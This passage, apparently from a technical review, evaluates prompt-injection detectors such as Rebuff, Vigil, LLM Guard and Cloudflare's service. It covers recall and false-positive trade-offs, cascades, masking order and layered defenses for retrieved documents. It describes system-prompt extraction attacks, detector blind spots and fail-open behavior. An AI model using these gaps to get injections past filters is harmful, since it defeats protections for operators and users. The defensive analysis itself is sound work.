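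No threshold on Vigil's comparison of prompt and answer could separate attacks from harmless prompts either, because harmless prompts received scores across almost the whole range.

### The tools as a whole

Gakh and Bahsi then combined the scanners. For Rebuff, any one check could flag a prompt. For Vigil, a prompt was flagged if both the classifier and the attack store flagged it, or if either a YARA rule or the canary check did. They also tested a combination of their own.

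| Tool | Recall | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 99.9% | 12.7% |
| Rebuff, modified | 98.1% | 3.4% |
| Vigil | 83.8% | 0% |
| Their own combination | 98.1% | 1.6% |

They recommend Vigil where false positives must be minimal and Rebuff for average needs. The figures support the general trade-off, but both recommendations call for some caution.

Vigil's false positive rate of zero was measured on only 1,000 prompts. Even if the researchers had fixed every threshold in advance, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3%. With one attack per 1,000 prompts, precision would then be only 22%. The harmless prompts were also ordinary requests to a document assistant, so few of them would have resembled attacks. Vigil's result also depends on how it combines its checks. According to another part of the paper, Vigil by default flags a prompt only if the YARA rules, the classifier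 and the store all match. Under that rule, recall could not have exceeded the YARA rules' 24.8%.

The version of Rebuff in the table differs from the one people could download. It uses GPT-4o as the judge, tuned thresholds and the rewritten canary instructions, and it treats a malformed answer from the judge as an attack. Its recall also includes attacks that only the canary check caught, after the model had answered. An application can still withhold the answer at that stage, but it has already paid for it, and any tool the model used has already run.

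The paper doesn't report false positives from the modified canary check, but the totals imply at least 6. Rebuff flagged 34 harmless prompts in all, while the attack store flagged 7, GPT-4o flagged 21 and phrase matching flagged none. Telling the model about the secret apparently makes it mention the secret in some ordinary answers.

Rebuff's four checks overlap in the attacks they miss. Their recalls are 33%, 87.5%, 86.8% and 72%, so if they were independent, together they would miss 0.3% of attacks. Rebuff missed 1.9%, about six times as many. The attack store, the judge and the canary check were all relatively weak on plain requests with altered spelling, so combining them helped less on those requests.

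The researchers' own combination flags a prompt if the YARA rules, the attack store or the canary check flags it, or if the classifier and GPT-4o both do. It has the same recall as Rebuff and half the false positives. This is a sensible rule because a close match with a known attack is stronger evidence than a classifier's score on unfamiliar text. But the researchers designed it after seeing how each scanner performed on these prompts, so it needs a test on new ones.

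Gakh and Bahsi's overall measure is not much help in choosing, because it gives recall too little weight. They used a version of F that gives precision far more weight because their test had 11 attacks for every harmless prompt, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 95.7%. With their version, GPT-4o scored 0.997 with a recall of 86.8% and still scored 0.995 with a recall of 63.8%.

The largest limitation is that every malicious prompt asks for the system prompt, and the thousands of variations come from a much smaller number of handwritten examples. The results therefore provide little evidence about jailbreaks or indirect injections. The classifier that did so well here had zero recall on Akinrele and Gowda's hard negatives at a 1% false positive rate.

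### Running the cheap checks first

Rebuff's judge reads every prompt, which is slow and expensive. A cascade runs cheap checks on everything and sends only some prompts to the expensive one. As an illustration, suppose rules take 0.2 milliseconds, an embedding takes 15, and a judge takes 800 but reads only 3% of prompts. The average delay is

0.2 + 15 + 0.03 × 800 = 39.2 milliseconds

The judge accounts for 24 of the 39 milliseconds in the average wait, even though it reads only 3% of prompts. If it read 10%, the average would rise to about 95 milliseconds. The average is also a poor guide to what users experience, because 97% of them wait 15 milliseconds and the rest wait more than 800.

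When one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a cascade of checks saves computation almost entirely by letting prompts that pass early skip the later checks. Blocking obvious attacks early saves very little. But the later checks can't catch an attack that the first stage lets through, so the first stage limits the recall of the whole cascade.

Suppose the lightweight checks send 90% of attacks and 3% of harmless prompts to a judge with the error rates that Gakh and Bahsi measured for GPT-4o, and that errors at the two stages are independent. The cascade catches 78% of attacks and flags 0.06% of harmless prompts. Using the judge for every prompt would catch 86.8% and flag 2.1%. The cascade is a good tradeoff for most applications, but its real false positive rate would probably be higher than 0.06%, because the harmless prompts that reach the judge are the ones that look like attacks, and a judge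 is more likely to get those wrong. Lan and colleagues also found that the share of prompts that must go to the judge can become very large if the operator wants to miss almost no attacks.

### Masking before or after the attack check

The order of checks also determines who sees personal data. Rebuff sends the prompt to OpenAI and keeps its attack store with another company, Pinecone. If the bank's customer includes her account number in a prompt, the number leaves the bank before the checks finish. A false alarm may then put her message into the attack store or a log of blocked prompts, where it could stay for years.

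Masking first avoids this. In Cankurt's LLM Guard example, the masking scanner runs before the toxicity and injection scanners, which then process the text with placeholders in it. However, a row of placeholders may raise or lower a classifier's score, and a name detector that wrongly masks a word in an override phrase could stop a rule from matching.

Running the attack check on masked text carries less risk if the model receives the same masked text. The risk is greater when the application later restores the masked values and passes the result to another model or tool, because the restored text has never been through an attack check.

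An operator can avoid most of the conflict by running local checks first. YARA rules and a small classifier can scan the original prompt in memory without sending or saving it. The filter then masks personal data and passes only the masked version to an outside embedding service, a remote judge or a log. The operator should use masked prompts to set the thresholds for those later checks, and mask the entries in the attack store in the same way, so that the filter compares masked text with masked text. Gakh and Bahsi tested only the attack scanners, so their results don't show how much masking would change recall.

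### Layers around retrieved documents

A layer can also correct the one before it. Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025), in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested three layers on applications that retrieve documents. The first scores each passage as

α × (distance to the nearest harmless example) − β × (distance to the nearest known attack)

where α and β are weights. A passage scores high if it is unlike the harmless examples and close to a known attack. Phrase matching supplements the score. The second layer marks the retrieved text as reference material and warns the model about instructions inside it. The third checks the model's answer for signs that an injection has worked.

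The researchers used 847 attacks and 500 harmless contexts, with seven models from the period of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1.

| Layers in use | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless contexts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | 0% |
| Filter | 41.0% | 8.2% |
| Filter and marked text | 23.4% | 6.4% |
| All three | 8.7% | 5.7% |

False positives fall as layers are added, which would be impossible if any layer could block a document and none could reverse another's decision. Ramakrishnan and Balaji explain that the last layer checks what the model did, so it can clear a document that the filter wrongly flagged. This plausibly explains the fall from 6.4% to 5.7%, but not the larger fall from 8.2% to 6.4%, because the second layer only changes the prompt and makes no decision about the document.

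A false-alarm rate of 5.7% is still high for routine use. If an assistant retrieves five documents for each question, and errors are independent, about a quarter of harmless questions would have at least one document flagged. Most false alarms came from text full of commands, such as technical manuals. Performance on ordinary tasks also fell to 94.3% of its original level. The attacks were fixed in advance, so the 8.7% doesn't measure how well the layers would work against an attacker who adapts to them.

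### A cloud service: Cloudflare

Companies can also buy these checks as part of a network service. Cloudflare offers one, AI Security for Apps (formerly Firewall for AI), alongside its web firewall. According to Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps*, the service detects prompt injection, personal data and unsafe topics, whichever model the customer uses. It adds the results to each request as metadata, and the customer writes firewall rules that act on them.

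Detecting an unsafe prompt is separate from deciding what to do with it. In *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*, Radwan and Deschamps give one example rule that records prompts in two categories and another that blocks every prompt flagged as unsafe. A customer can record prompts first, check what the rule would have blocked, and turn on blocking later. Customers can also combine these rules with limits on how many requests a user may send.

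The unsafe-topic check uses Llama Guard 3, which labels prompts by 13 categories of harmful content. That model did badly on injections in Li and Liu's test, so it can't replace a dedicated injection check. Cloudflare's injection check scores each prompt from 1 to 99, and a lower score means an attack is more likely. In Rebuff, a higher score means an attack is more likely, so a customer who switches between the two must reverse the comparison and choose a new threshold.

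Cloudflare runs the checks at the same time instead of in a cascade. The delay depends on the slowest check and doesn't grow as the company adds more, but every check uses computing power on every prompt. Each analysis has a limit of two seconds, after which the service uses the results of the checks that have finished.

That limit means an unfinished check can't block a prompt. Gakh and Bahsi's version of Rebuff does the opposite and treats a failed judgement as an attack. If 1% of checks fail at random, letting those prompts through reduces the check's recall by about 1%, while blocking them adds almost one percentage point to its false positive rate. Letting them through is probably right for a public chatbot, but an assistant that can move money might reasonably refuse until the check has finished.

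Radwan and Deschamps also say that the service records the results of the analysis but not the text of the prompt, which keeps personal data out of the logs. Someone investigating a complaint can therefore see that the filter flagged a message, and in which category, but needs a copy of the message from elsewhere to judge whether the filter was right.
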